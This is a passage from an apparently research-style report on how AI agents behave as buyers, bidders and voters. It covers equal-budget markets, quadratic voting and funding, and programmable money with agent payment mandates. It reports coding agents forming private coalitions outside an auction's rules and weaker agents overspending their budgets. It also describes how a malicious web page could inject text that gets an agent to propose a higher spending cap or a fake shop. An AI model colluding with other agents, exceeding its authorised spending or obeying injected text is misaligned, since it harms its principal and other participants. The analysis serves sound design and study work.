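The result is promising but is only weak evidence about a real market. Another language model wrote the paragraphs from each simulated student's true values, so they were probably more complete than what a busy student would write. Soumalias and colleagues also gave every course unlimited seats to isolate how well the system learned preferences, so the students never competed. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) studied auctions for bundles of goods. Their best design came close to an efficient result with a fifth of the questions that an older method needed.

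An agent that misreads its principal can leave that person much worse off, even when budgets are equal. Suppose Ana's agent wrongly reports that she values compute and data at 50 each. Both prices settle at 100, Ben buys all the compute, and Ana gets the data. Her bundle is worth 20 to her instead of 66.7.

### Unequal agents with equal budgets

An agent's bargaining skill also affects the price its user gets. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a spending limit. Compared with two copies of a strong model negotiating, a weak model selling to a strong one earned about 9.5% less on average, and a weak model buying from a strong one paid up to 2% more. Weaker models also broke their instructions more often. The smallest one overspent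 its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for most of the stronger models.

Those models are now old, and newer ones make fewer blunders. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested supply-chain negotiations, the most basic models accepted loss-making contracts 22.4% of the time and flagship models never did. But an agent can avoid losses and still get an unequal deal.

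Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to testing whether equal budgets offset unequal skill. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had copies of its Claude model trade their belongings for them. In two of four parallel markets, a random half of the participants got Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the rest got the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

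Equal budgets did not close the gap, and the people who did worse did not notice it, rating their deals as fair as everyone else did. Twenty-eight people had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, and 11 of them preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from a single company and had unequal belongings to sell, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other markets.

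Equal budgets could make haggling worse in one respect, because every seller would know how much every buyer can spend. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, buyers' agents sometimes paid more than the retail price after revealing a generous budget, because the seller used that budget as the starting point for bargaining.

A market like Course Match avoids this because nobody haggles. Everyone faces the same prices, and software buys the best bundle for each person. A better agent can then help its principal mainly by describing their preferences more accurately, or by misreporting them. None of these experiments tested unequal agents in such a market, but its design removes the advantage that Opus had over Haiku. The operator could narrow the remaining gap by offering everyone an interview with the same agent, although people would have to trust it with their preferences.

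*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals for cases where haggling is unavoidable, including a basic service open to everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would protect weak agents from strong ones, but they could also shut people with weak agents out of the best offers. Dworkin faced a similar problem, since two survivors with equal clamshells will not live equally well if one is disabled. He proposed compensation modelled on the insurance people would have bought before knowing their luck. A fund that buys better agents for people who can't afford them would follow the same logic.

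### When lying pays

In a small market, an agent can gain by misreporting. Suppose Ben's agent claims that he values compute at 79 and data at 21. The price of compute rises to 158 and the price of data falls to 42. Ben still buys all the data, now for 42, and spends the rest of his budget on 37% of the compute. His bundle is worth about 62 to him instead of 50, while Ana's is worth about 51 to her instead of 66.7.

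The trick fails in a large market. If there are a thousand people like Ana and a thousand like Ben, one Ben cannot noticeably change the prices. He already gets the best bundle he can afford at those prices, so lying can't get him a better one. Budish's method is truthful in this sense when the market is large enough. According to *Further progress on course allocation* by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang (2023), real markets may be too small, but the profitable lies were hard to find, and the flaw seems fixable.

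Agents weaken both these protections. An agent that can simulate the market thousands of times overnight may easily find a lie that a student could not. And if one company's model bids for all thousand Bens and gives the same false report for each, prices move just as they did with two people. The second protection therefore depends on the number of independent decision-makers, which may be far smaller than the number of bidders.

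Other rules reward guessing rivals' bids rather than lying. In Feeding America's auction, winners pay what they bid, so a good bidder tries to offer slightly more than the next-highest bid. Prendergast argued for charging winners the second-highest bid, which makes such guesses less useful, but the group preferred the clarity of paying what you bid. Agents can forecast rivals' bids far better than a food bank's staff can, so the case for the second-price rule is stronger for them. Bidding also depends on how the auction presents the choice. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares sealed second-price bids with an auction in which the price rises and bidders drop out, and concludes that simple interfaces steer language-model agents. Earlier experiments found that people also bid more truthfully when they watch the price rise.

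### Saving, selling and side deals

The designers of a scheme that runs repeatedly have to decide what happens to unspent credits. Wharton cancels them at the end of each term so that students don't have to work out how much to save. Feeding America lets food banks save their credits, called shares, because one that finds nothing useful today should be able to wait for a better load. It stops giving shares to any food bank that has accumulated 200,000. It also lets smaller food banks borrow shares, since a truckload of the most popular food can require more than they have. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used borrowed shares.

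Hoarding would be easier for agents than for people because agents do not get impatient. If everyone receives 10 credits a day for computing time, an agent that saves for 90 days has 900 to spend on the night before a deadline, while a person who spends their credits every day has 10. Capping balances at 50 credits would limit this and still let people save for a busy week. The supply of credits also has to grow with the supply of goods, as Feeding America's does, or prices will drift and past prices will become a poor guide to bidding.

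Prendergast thinks the food auction works partly because new loads arrive every day and the food banks expect to keep taking part indefinitely. Agents may behave differently when they know the auction will end. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents bid for time on one shared machine, usually with 1,000 credits each. In one version, one agent started with 1,500. It won first place in 45% of the rounds it entered while it still had most of its credits, but in only 11% once it had less than a third left. The extra credits gave the agent an early advantage, which it lost by spending too quickly. With some other models, the advantage lasted.

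The agents were told to decide the order mainly by bids, but they also made arrangements that were not part of the auction's rules. Through private messages, the more recent models agreed to take turns, repaid earlier favours and sometimes favoured an ally over an agent with an equally good request. With one model, coalitions formed in 27% of rounds, but in none when the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Some of these alliances later broke down into bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the arrangements made the agents better or worse off as a group. But a credit is worth less to somebody whose agent is outside the coalition, so equal budgets no longer give people equal access.

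Letting people sell credits for cash creates a different problem, because their budgets would no longer be equal. If Ben sells Ana 50 of his credits, she can buy all the compute, and he gets only the data and her money. Both may prefer that. But a third person who sold nothing would then have to bid against someone with more credits, and people short of cash would be the most likely to sell. Feeding America bans such sales because it does not want a food bank's access to food to depend on how much money it can raise.

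A ban on selling credits is not enough if people can resell what the credits buy. Wharton can tie a course seat to a named student, but an agent can use computing time to run jobs for anyone who pays. The operator would have to check whose work is running, which is intrusive, or accept some resale and limit how much each person can buy. Side payments are even harder to police. One traveller's agent can pay another traveller's agent $20 not to bid for a room, without any credits changing hands.

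### People without agents

If 400 of a town's 1,000 residents have no agent and so never bid, the other 600 can buy everything, at prices roughly 40% lower. At Feeding America, unspent shares helped the food banks that needed food most, because the ones that saved their shares were already well supplied. In a town, unspent budgets would probably help better-off residents instead, since people without agents are likely to be poorer or older than average.

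Feeding America offered to bid on behalf of any food bank that found the system intimidating. None accepted, except to cover a director's holiday. Prendergast takes this as a sign that small food banks were coping well. That may be right, but they had staff and three months of practice before the auction began. A resident who has never used an agent might need help and still not ask for it.

The operator could give such residents a standing order that buys a basic bundle each week unless they choose something else. This would at least keep their credits in use, so other bidders could not get their share for nothing. It would not suit people who refuse to take part in any market, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that they would need separate arrangements. The town could reserve two-fifths of the computing time for people to book at the library desk.

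## Does quadratic voting or funding work when agents cast the votes?

Equal budgets work well for allocating a slot on a supercomputer, which only one person uses, but badly for things that people share, such as a park or the target of an energy mission, because everyone can hope that someone else will pay. Quadratic voting lets people buy votes on shared decisions at a rising price. One vote on a question costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. Legislators and online donors have used these methods for years, but most of the evidence about AI agents as voters comes from experiments.

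### Why the price is squared

Suppose a group has to choose between A and B, and one voter would gain *u* if A won. Each extra vote raises A's chance of winning by *q*. Buying *v* votes therefore brings an expected gain of *quv* and costs *v*². One more vote is worth *qu* and costs about 2*v*, so the voter stops buying at

*v* = *qu*/2

If *q* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much the outcome matters to them, and the side with more at stake in total wins. Suppose three people would each gain 10 from A, and one person would gain 50 from B. The three together buy three votes for every five that the one person buys, so B wins even though the majority prefers A. Only a quadratic price has this effect, because only then does the cost of the next vote rise by the same amount with each vote bought. At a flat price, anyone who valued a vote at more than its price would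 keep buying, and the voter who cared most or had the most money would decide the outcome.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proves that the result becomes efficient as the group grows. The proof assumes that voters act independently, that a dollar is worth the same to each of them, and that their gains and losses are independent draws from a distribution everyone knows. The paper also shows that *q* is not quite the same for everyone. If most people lean toward A, a rare voter with an extreme preference for B may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that a group contains such a voter is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size.

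### Matching donations

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, extend the idea to projects that anyone can propose. If people donate *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *cₙ* to a project, a sponsor adds enough money for the project to receive

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)²

With ordinary donations, people stop giving when another dollar for the project is worth only a dollar to them. If 100 people benefit equally, the project stops growing when another dollar would still bring them $100 of benefit in total. Under the quadratic formula, if donor *i* has given *cᵢ*, another dollar from them raises the project's funding by the sum of the square roots of all the donations, divided by √*cᵢ*. That donor stops when another dollar of funding is worth √*cᵢ* divided by that sum to them. These fractions add up to one across all donors, so the project grows until another dollar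 is worth a dollar to all of them combined. For this result to hold, donors must think only of their own benefit and ignore the cost of the subsidy, and the organiser must be able to tell people apart.

The last condition is essential because both formulas reward anyone who can pose as many people. One voter with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but 100 identities with one credit each can buy 100 votes in total. If each identity receives 100 credits, they can buy 1,000. In funding, $100 from one donor attracts no subsidy, while $1 from each of 100 accounts attracts $9,900. Someone who runs all the accounts and owns the project keeps that subsidy as profit. Shrinking the subsidy does not solve the problem. If the sponsor pays only a tenth of it, someone who gives their own project $1 from each of 20 accounts spends $20 and gets back $58.

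### Trials in Colorado and California

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019, when they had $40 million to spend and more than 100 bills that together would have cost over $120 million. The Colorado Sun (2019) reports that each member had picked 15 bills the year before, which left many bills with similar totals. Quadratic voting produced a clearer ranking, with a bill on the gender pay gap at the top.

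The ranking did not settle the budget, because party leaders funded some low-ranked bills anyway. Members also seem to have withheld votes from two major proposals that they expected to pass regardless. This was sensible, since a vote on a certain winner has a *q* of nearly zero, but it means the totals do not show how much each bill mattered to members. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and the senator who ran that process thought it reached a similar outcome with less complication. The trial shows that legislators can use the method, but not that it gave Colorado a better budget.

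Colorado legislators voted anonymously, which protected them from pressure. The legislature kept using quadratic voting, and Senate Republicans joined in 2022, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, the foundation that supplied the software. In January 2024 a Denver judge banned the anonymous version because the public had a right to know how its representatives had voted, as Roberts reports in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*. Secrecy also makes votes harder to buy, so its conflict with the public's right to know is hard to avoid.

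In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) ran an experiment on four California ballot propositions and resampled the responses to simulate thousands of elections. Average welfare was higher under quadratic voting than under majority voting. Minorities also won more often under quadratic voting than under storable votes, a system in which people save votes for the issues they care about most. Some of those additional wins came when the majority had more at stake and should have won.

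### Fake donors at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a grants platform for open-source software and other public goods, has used quadratic funding for years. Each round has a fixed subsidy pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, so whatever a fraudster gains comes out of other projects' subsidies. The figures below come from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, except the flagged share for round 13, which is calculated from other numbers in the brief.

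| Round | Estimated share of fake accounts | Share of accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| 13 | 14.1% | about 12% |
| 14 | 22.1% | 35.8% |

In round 14, held in 2022, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors and removed their influence on the subsidies. It estimated that this protected $879,000. But it also estimated that only about 9,900 accounts were fake. If that estimate is right, at least 6,000 of the flagged contributors were honest. Gitcoin had cut its human reviews from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000 but gave its software less reliable training examples. Many of the fake donors were hoping that the projects would later give free tokens to everyone who had donated, not trying to steal subsidies, but their donations still distorted the results.

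Real people can distort the results too. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found a significant amount of reciprocal backing on Gitcoin, which could be a sign of deals. When Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, six complained that the formula rewarded the most popular projects too heavily. Miller and colleagues explain this by modifying the theory so that donors care about each other's benefits as well as their own. The formula then gives their project too much, and a large circle of friends can take money from smaller groups.

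### What the defences cost honest communities

Gitcoin's first defence was to score identities. Donors who linked accounts such as GitHub or Google increased the weight of their donations from 50% to as much as 150% of the standard amount. This makes fake accounts more expensive, but it also favours people with the time and willingness to verify. In Gitcoin's example, 20 of 100 accounts are fake. If only 20 people verify fully and another 20 partially, keeping out the fakes also excludes the 40 real people who didn't verify.

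Pairwise limits instead reduce the subsidy that two donors bring in together the more often they support the same projects. This is possible because the subsidy can be divided among pairs of donors. For example, 100 accounts that donate $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and every pair brings in $2, which adds up to the $9,900 above. Gitcoin used such limits in its seventh round, according to a comment on *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, the proposal that introduced them. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* credits them with reducing the dominance of the leading projects by 20 to 30%. However, the limits also reduce the subsidy from friends and colleagues who honestly support the same causes. An attacker can also compensate by adding accounts, because doubling their number roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

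Miller and colleagues designed a stronger discount, which rewards agreement between donors from different groups. On Gitcoin, donors belong to the same group if they gave to the same project. Suppose two people each give $1 to a mapping project. The ordinary formula adds $2. Under the discount, the project gets $1 if each of them also gave $1 to a different second project, and nothing if they chose the same second project or gave to no other project. (Gitcoin then scales these amounts to fit the pool.)

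Of the 38 rounds after Gitcoin introduced the discount in late 2023, 32 used it alone or blended with the old formula. All eight managers thought it distributed money better, although half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One pointed out its main flaw, that donors who independently reach the same good judgement lose influence. Attackers can also game the discount by having each of the 100 fake accounts give a second dollar to a different decoy project, which raises the subsidy before scaling from nothing to $4,950.

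These defences can sharply reduce a project's subsidy, as happened in a round in October 2025. A software project called Recon ranked fifth by the amount donated and thirteenth by the number of donors, but 28th by subsidy. When its co-founder asked why in the discussion of Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), Giveth, which ran the round, replied that only nine of the donations, worth about $150, had qualified for matching. Four of those came from people who had given to no other project, so the discount made them count for very little. Real supporters who never completed the identity checks may have given Recon hundreds of dollars, but the rules provided no way to identify them.

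### Agents as voters and delegates

Much of the case for letting agents vote is that many people don't vote. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that turnout often falls well below 10% in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals through blockchain software. Agents can also read every project's description on Gitcoin, which few donors have time to do.

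Capponi and colleagues tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each one, software collected the proposal, the forum discussion, the history of the voting and the market's reaction. A language model then chose an option and explained its choice. They report that its choices agreed strongly with how people had voted. But the model's information included how the votes were building up and how prices moved within three days of the proposal, so it may partly have been following other voters and traders. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, is therefore too generous in taking the agreement as a sign that language models can already approximate a typical voter.

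The DAO-AI voter also doesn't represent any particular person, because it is instructed to choose whatever maximises the organisation's long-term growth. A delegate, by contrast, has to predict what one person wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which builds on a 2024 paper by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that people always prefer the policies of their own side's candidate.

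The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But quadratic voting also requires an agent to know how strongly its principal feels, and a choice between two policies reveals little about that. When people pay for votes, an agent that believes its principal cares four times as much about a question as they do will buy four times as many votes as it should and spend 16 times as much.

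Agents may also differ in how well they vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) gives models a set of preferences and an election, calculates the ballot that would serve those preferences best, and checks whether the models find it. If some agents are much better at this than others, quadratic voting loses part of its justification. An agent that can tell which votes will be close will buy more votes there and none elsewhere, so people with equally strong feelings will no longer have equal influence. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) tests agents that bargain and vote on behalf of three constituencies. It records every plan that leaves a constituency worse off than it would be with no agreement, which is a useful measure of whether delegates protect the people they represent.

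Projects differ in how much they leave to agents:

- *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes an organisation in which agents built from profiles of its stakeholders score each proposal, and the total becomes the decision without any human approval.
- In a 2025 funding round, Gitcoin based half of each project's subsidy on donations and half on evaluations by AI and human reviewers.
- DeepGov, an experiment in Gitcoin's community that year, created three AI "politicians" with different values. Each proposed a way to divide $25,000 among software projects, and people voted on which of the three should control the money.

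DeepGov requires much less of the technology than a personal delegate would, because people can read three complete proposals before they vote. However, they can choose only from those three.

### When agents vote alike

Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge what a project is worth to their principals by about $10. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about $320. If all the agents run on one model and make the same error, the total is wrong by $10,000. Lalley and Weyl's proof relies on independence in a similar way.

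There is still little direct evidence that delegates built on one model vote alike, but agents can influence each other. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), groups of 12 agents with evenly balanced opinions wrote short posts over six rounds and voted on each other's posts. Seeing a feed made their wording more alike. Similar wording does not imply similar votes, but the result is a reason for caution when agents read the same forum before voting.

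Discounts for correlated donors would handle this badly. If thousands of people use the same popular assistant and it recommends the same five projects to all of them, the discount would treat them much like a ring of fake accounts. Meanwhile, an attacker could tell each fake account to pick different projects to avoid the discount. The discount limits the damage from a shared error, but it does this by reducing the influence of people who did nothing wrong.

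Agents also make deliberate pacts easier. Suppose ten voters have 100 credits each and each cares about a different question. Alone, each buys 10 votes on their own question. If they agree to spend 10 credits each on all ten questions, every question gets about 32 votes for the same total number of credits. People struggle to keep such promises. Buterin and colleagues give an example in which the scheme pays a tenth of the full subsidy, and 100 donors each put $1,000 into a shared project and split the proceeds. A member who secretly gives nothing ends up about $800 better off, so the group tends to break up.

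That protection is weaker among agents, because one operator may control them all, or they may refuse to pay until they have checked everyone else's payment on a public blockchain. The coding agents that took turns in Kumar and colleagues' auctions cooperated using only private messages and a memory of earlier rounds. Encrypted ballots would make such pacts harder to enforce if agents could not prove which ballots they cast, but these ballots remain too awkward to use beyond medium-sized groups, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*.

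### Real money or equal credits

If people buy votes with real money, the rich have more influence. If two people care equally about an issue but a dollar matters a tenth as much to one of them, that person will buy ten times as many votes. Because 100 times the spending buys only 10 times the votes, quadratic pricing reduces the advantage of wealth but does not remove it. Buterin and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that society has already distributed wealth fairly.

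The usual reply, studied in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), is to give everyone the same number of voice credits, which have no cash value, to spend across many questions. People then put more votes on the questions that matter most to them, but the credits no longer show who cares more overall. If everyone has 100 credits, someone with a mild interest in one question and none in the rest will spend them all on it and cast 10 votes, as many as someone whose home depends on the answer can. Equal credits therefore work better when a ballot has many questions and everybody has a stake in several of them.

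Organisers may also be tempted to give their best supporters extra credits. DeepGov gave every voter 100 credits, plus five for each dollar they had donated through Gitcoin, so someone who had given $1,000 had 5,100. In a DeepGov vote that uses quadratic voting, that person can cast about 71 votes on one option, while someone who had never donated can cast 10.

False identities are also more valuable when voters receive equal credits than when they spend real money, because each identity comes with a free budget. Without reliable proof of personhood, credits are therefore safest in groups that already know their members, such as a legislature or a university.

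## Can money be programmed to limit what agents buy?

Voting credits can buy only votes. Programmers can put similar limits on real money, so that an agent can spend it only at certain shops, up to a certain amount or before a certain date. Tools for limiting AI agents' spending already exist, but all the pilots that have reported figures involve people spending vouchers and subsidies.

### Conditions on a payment and conditions on money

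A programmable payment moves ordinary money automatically when some condition holds, such as a standing order that pays the rent on the first of each month. The rule sits in the bank's software, and the landlord receives money with no rule attached. With programmable money, the rule stays attached to the money when it changes hands. If a government issued a dollar that worked only in food shops, a grocer who received it might be able to spend it only in other food shops.

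The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper*, first published in June 2023, describes a drawback of such restrictions. Money is useful partly because it is fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace any other. If a currency splits into food dollars, transport dollars and dollars that expire in June, people will no longer accept them interchangeably.

Singapore's central bank proposes purpose-bound money as a compromise. A restricted token holds ordinary digital money as collateral and releases it to the shop once a purchase meets the token's conditions. The restriction applies only to the buyer, so the shop can spend the money on anything.

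### Three ways to limit one purchase

Suppose a runner asks an agent to buy trail shoes for at most $100, from either of two shops, by Friday evening. These limits could be built into a signed instruction, the runner's wallet or the money itself.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is now turning it into a standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

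1. The agent drafts the limits, and the runner approves them on a screen that no language model controls. The result is a signed "open mandate", which also contains a key that identifies the agent.
2. The agent finds a pair for $92 and signs a "closed mandate" that gives the shop, the order and the price.
3. The company that holds the runner's card details compares the two mandates and releases a payment credential only if they match. The shop makes a similar check on the order.

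Ordinary code carries out these checks, so a persuasive message cannot bypass them. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour.

A smart-contract wallet is a blockchain account that a program controls. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* explains how an owner can let someone else spend from one. The owner signs a permission that sets who may spend, in which currency, how much per period, and when the permission starts and ends. The owner can revoke it at any time. The permission has no field for merchants, so an agent allowed to spend $100 by Friday could pay a shop the owner never chose. Alchemy, which sells wallet software, also lets owners list the blockchain programs an agent may use. Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft standard for such permissions, does not specify how wallets must enforce them and warns that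 users have to trust their wallet's software.

With purpose-bound money, the runner would put $100 into tokens whose code lists the two shops and Friday's deadline. If the agent sends $92 of tokens to a listed shop in time, the code releases $92 to the shop. After the deadline, the runner can recover the rest. In the Singaporean design, a token sent to an unlisted account can keep its restrictions, so a fake shop could not cash it. But the fake shop might be able to spend it at one of the listed shops, so the runner would also have to block transfers to anyone except those two shops.

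### What the limits stop

The table assumes that the runner has set only a $100 cap on each payment, the list of two shops and the deadline.

| What the agent does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Chooses a $140 pair | The cap |
| Pays a fake shop $60 | The merchant list |
| Orders on Saturday, after the runner has bought a pair elsewhere | The deadline |
| Buys the wrong size for $90 | Nothing |
| Pays $95 when the other listed shop charges $80 | Nothing |
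| Buys a $100 gift card at a listed shop | Nothing |
| Places two orders for $90 each | Nothing |

AP2's *Payment Mandate* offers a separate limit on total spending, which would stop the second $90 order. Without that limit, AP2 tells the agent's software not to submit overlapping orders, but lets payment companies decide whether to reject them. Other caps have similar gaps. Dakota, a payments company, warns that if each payee has its own budget, adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend. For example, a $100 limit at each of five shops allows $500. MetaMask, a popular wallet, offers a daily limit, but an agent limited to $100 a day could spend $100 just before the limit resets and another $100 just after.

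AP2 can also restrict an order to particular product codes and quantities, which would stop the agent from buying the gift card or the wrong size. But the runner would then have to know the exact product in advance, and choosing it is much of the agent's purpose.

The limits on this list are meant to keep the worst loss small, and none of them makes the agent shop well. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page gives the agent new instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that limiting the worst loss is the right aim, because firm limits increase the number of tasks people can safely delegate. For example, the runner can leave an agent unattended if the most it can lose is $100.

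Spending limits protect an agent's principal much better than they protect anyone else. For example, an agent that stays under its spending cap can still flood a hotel with messages.

### Pilots in Singapore and India

Singapore finished the first phase of its trials in October 2022. At the time, the Monetary Authority considered the case for a public digital currency "not compelling for now", according to The Asian Banker's *MAS report on potential uses of a purpose-bound digital Singapore dollar* (2022). CryptoSlate's *DBS launches programmable money live pilot for Singapore government vouchers* reports that the bank DBS planned a four-week trial of digital vouchers with about 1,000 consumers and six merchants. A trial of that size can test whether the software works at a till, but it reveals little about whether restrictions change what people buy. The authority later adopted purpose-bound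 money as a common protocol and announced four more trials, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS lays foundation for safe and innovative use of digital money*.

India has gone further by paying food subsidies in digital rupees that recipients could redeem only for eligible goods at designated shops. People in Gujarat, Puducherry and Chandigarh received these subsidies in the year to March 2026, according to Eastern Mirror's *RBI expands e-rupee pilots, starts tokenised credit deposit trial*. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI to push e-rupee via welfare schemes, cross-border payments* reports at least ten pilots. The digital rupee has 12 million users and has handled more than 175 million transactions, according to Angel One's *Digital Rupee Pilot Hits 12 Million Users, 175 Million Transactions*, but most of its uses are unrestricted. The amount in retail circulation fell by 24% over the year, to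 7.71 billion rupees, so the welfare schemes have not yet made the currency popular.

A farm scheme in Maharashtra covers 80% of the cost of equipment from approved vendors. Farmers get the subsidy in advance, so they no longer have to pay the full price and wait months for a refund. The restriction does not rule out misuse, although an official quoted in Fintech News Singapore's *India Pilots Welfare Distribution via E-Rupee to Boost CBDC Adoption* says it means that "funds cannot be misused". If a vendor invoices 100,000 rupees for a pump that costs 80,000, the payment meets every condition in the code, but the subsidy covers the whole real price and the farmer pays nothing.

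### What the law allows

US law leaves people free to set limits on their own agents. The GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or block transactions when legally obliged to, but it does not regulate what holders buy.

In the EU, anyone who holds a stablecoin tied to a single official currency can redeem it at face value at any time. That right would undermine a stablecoin that worked only in food shops, because holders could exchange it for ordinary money. Purpose-bound tokens probably avoid the problem, since the token's code holds the stablecoin until the buyer meets the token's conditions.

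Governments are warier of restrictions on central bank digital currencies, which are digital money issued by the state. A January 2025 executive order bars US agencies from issuing one. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a digital euro would allow conditional payments but ban programmable money, which it defines as units with built-in logic that limits their fungibility. The British government and the Bank of England have said they would not program a digital pound. Ledger Insights reported in 2023 that several central banks had given similar assurances. India's food subsidies show that not every central bank agrees.

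### A food-only grant can pay for anything

Economists also call money fungible when a person can use one pot of it in place of another. Such substitution can defeat a restriction somebody else has imposed.

Suppose a household has $1,000 a month and spends $300 of it on food. It then receives a $200 grant that it can spend only on food. It can buy $200 of its usual groceries with the grant and the other $100 with cash. That leaves $900 for everything else instead of $700, even though the whole grant went on food. The restriction changes what the household buys only if it would have spent less than $200 on food had the $200 come as cash.

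In theory, this household should treat the grant as cash. If it spends 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash on food, the grant should raise its food spending by only $20. Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro tested this prediction in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018), using the purchases of nearly half a million households at a US grocery chain. They found that households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar from SNAP, the main US food benefit, on food, compared with 10 cents or less of each extra dollar of cash. This was true even of households that already spent more on food than they received in benefits. At that rate, the $200 grant would raise food spending by $100 to $120.

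Hastings and Shapiro suggest that people keep mental accounts and count food benefits as part of the food budget. An agent that manages all of a household's money and is told to get the most from it would have no reason to do this. It would use the benefits to free up cash, and their effect on food spending would fall by about four-fifths. This prediction could be wrong, because language models learn from human writing and may copy human habits, and a household could tell its agent to keep a separate food budget. An agent that handles only groceries could not move the cash it saves to other uses, though the household still could.

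A funder could pay only for food purchases above the household's usual $300. But it would need an estimate of what each household would have spent anyway, and households would have the same incentive to manipulate that baseline as the factories that earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23.

Fungibility is much less of a problem when principals limit their own agents. The runner wants the $100 cap to work, but the agent might get around it if it also controls an account without a cap.

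### Conditions that code cannot judge

A program can easily check a price cap or a deadline, but many instructions are less precise. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A limit on the row number is easy to check, but a seat behind a pillar in row five would satisfy it. If a merchant is unsure what the user wants, AP2 lets it send the decision back to the user. This is sensible, but it makes using an agent less convenient.

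Other conditions depend on information from outside the payment system. The Monetary Authority suggests that purpose-bound money could hold the payment for an online order until the goods arrive. A blockchain program cannot check a delivery itself, so it relies on an "oracle", a service that supplies outside data. A courier's scan shows that a box arrived but not what was in it, and a seller who controls the scan can collect the money without sending anything. The authority recommends trusted data providers and independent audits of the code. It also says that a disputed payment could be paused, though somebody would then have to settle the dispute, as a card company does today.

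The limits can also be wrong. AP2's documentation defines the payment cap in cents, but its example cap is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that confused the two would set a limit a hundred times too high or too low. Because the agent drafts the limits for the user to approve, a malicious web page could get it to propose a higher cap or add a fake shop to the list of allowed shops, and a user in a hurry might approve it.

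### Selling what restricted money buys

Restricting what money can buy does not restrict what buyers do with the goods. Someone with a token that works only for baby formula can buy $100 of formula and resell it for $70 in cash. Blocking transfers of the token does not prevent this.

A dishonest shop makes the exchange easier. It can accept a $100 token, hand over $80 in cash and no goods, and keep $20. This works because the money the shop receives has no restrictions. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that shops exchanged about 1.5% of food benefits for cash this way between 2012 and 2014. The small share suggests that inspections, penalties and inconvenience deter most people. Agents would face less inconvenience reselling data or, as in equal-budget markets, computing time.

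### Who controls the limits

The main civil-liberties objection is that a government that can restrict money for a good purpose could also restrict it to control people. It could make savings expire, or stop people from donating to an opposition party. Payments in restricted money can also reveal what people buy. The Monetary Authority's answer to the privacy problem is to separate the body that issues the money from the body that sets its conditions, so that neither sees everything. This would protect people less if both bodies answered to the same government.

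Supporters can reply that principals may set the limits themselves. AP2 describes the user as the "ultimate authority", and the runner who caps an agent at $100 can still buy a $140 pair in person. This is a good answer for limits that people can remove. It is weaker when a bank or employer insists on the limits, and it does not apply to somebody who depends on a restricted benefit.

It also matters who can change the conditions later. In the Singaporean design, whoever creates a purpose-bound token can add or remove shops for as long as the token exists. Someone who received a food grant could find the next day that the only shop within walking distance is no longer on the list. A public scheme could prevent this by allowing shops to be added after it issues the money but removed only for fraud.

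## Can payment networks and platforms enforce the rules?

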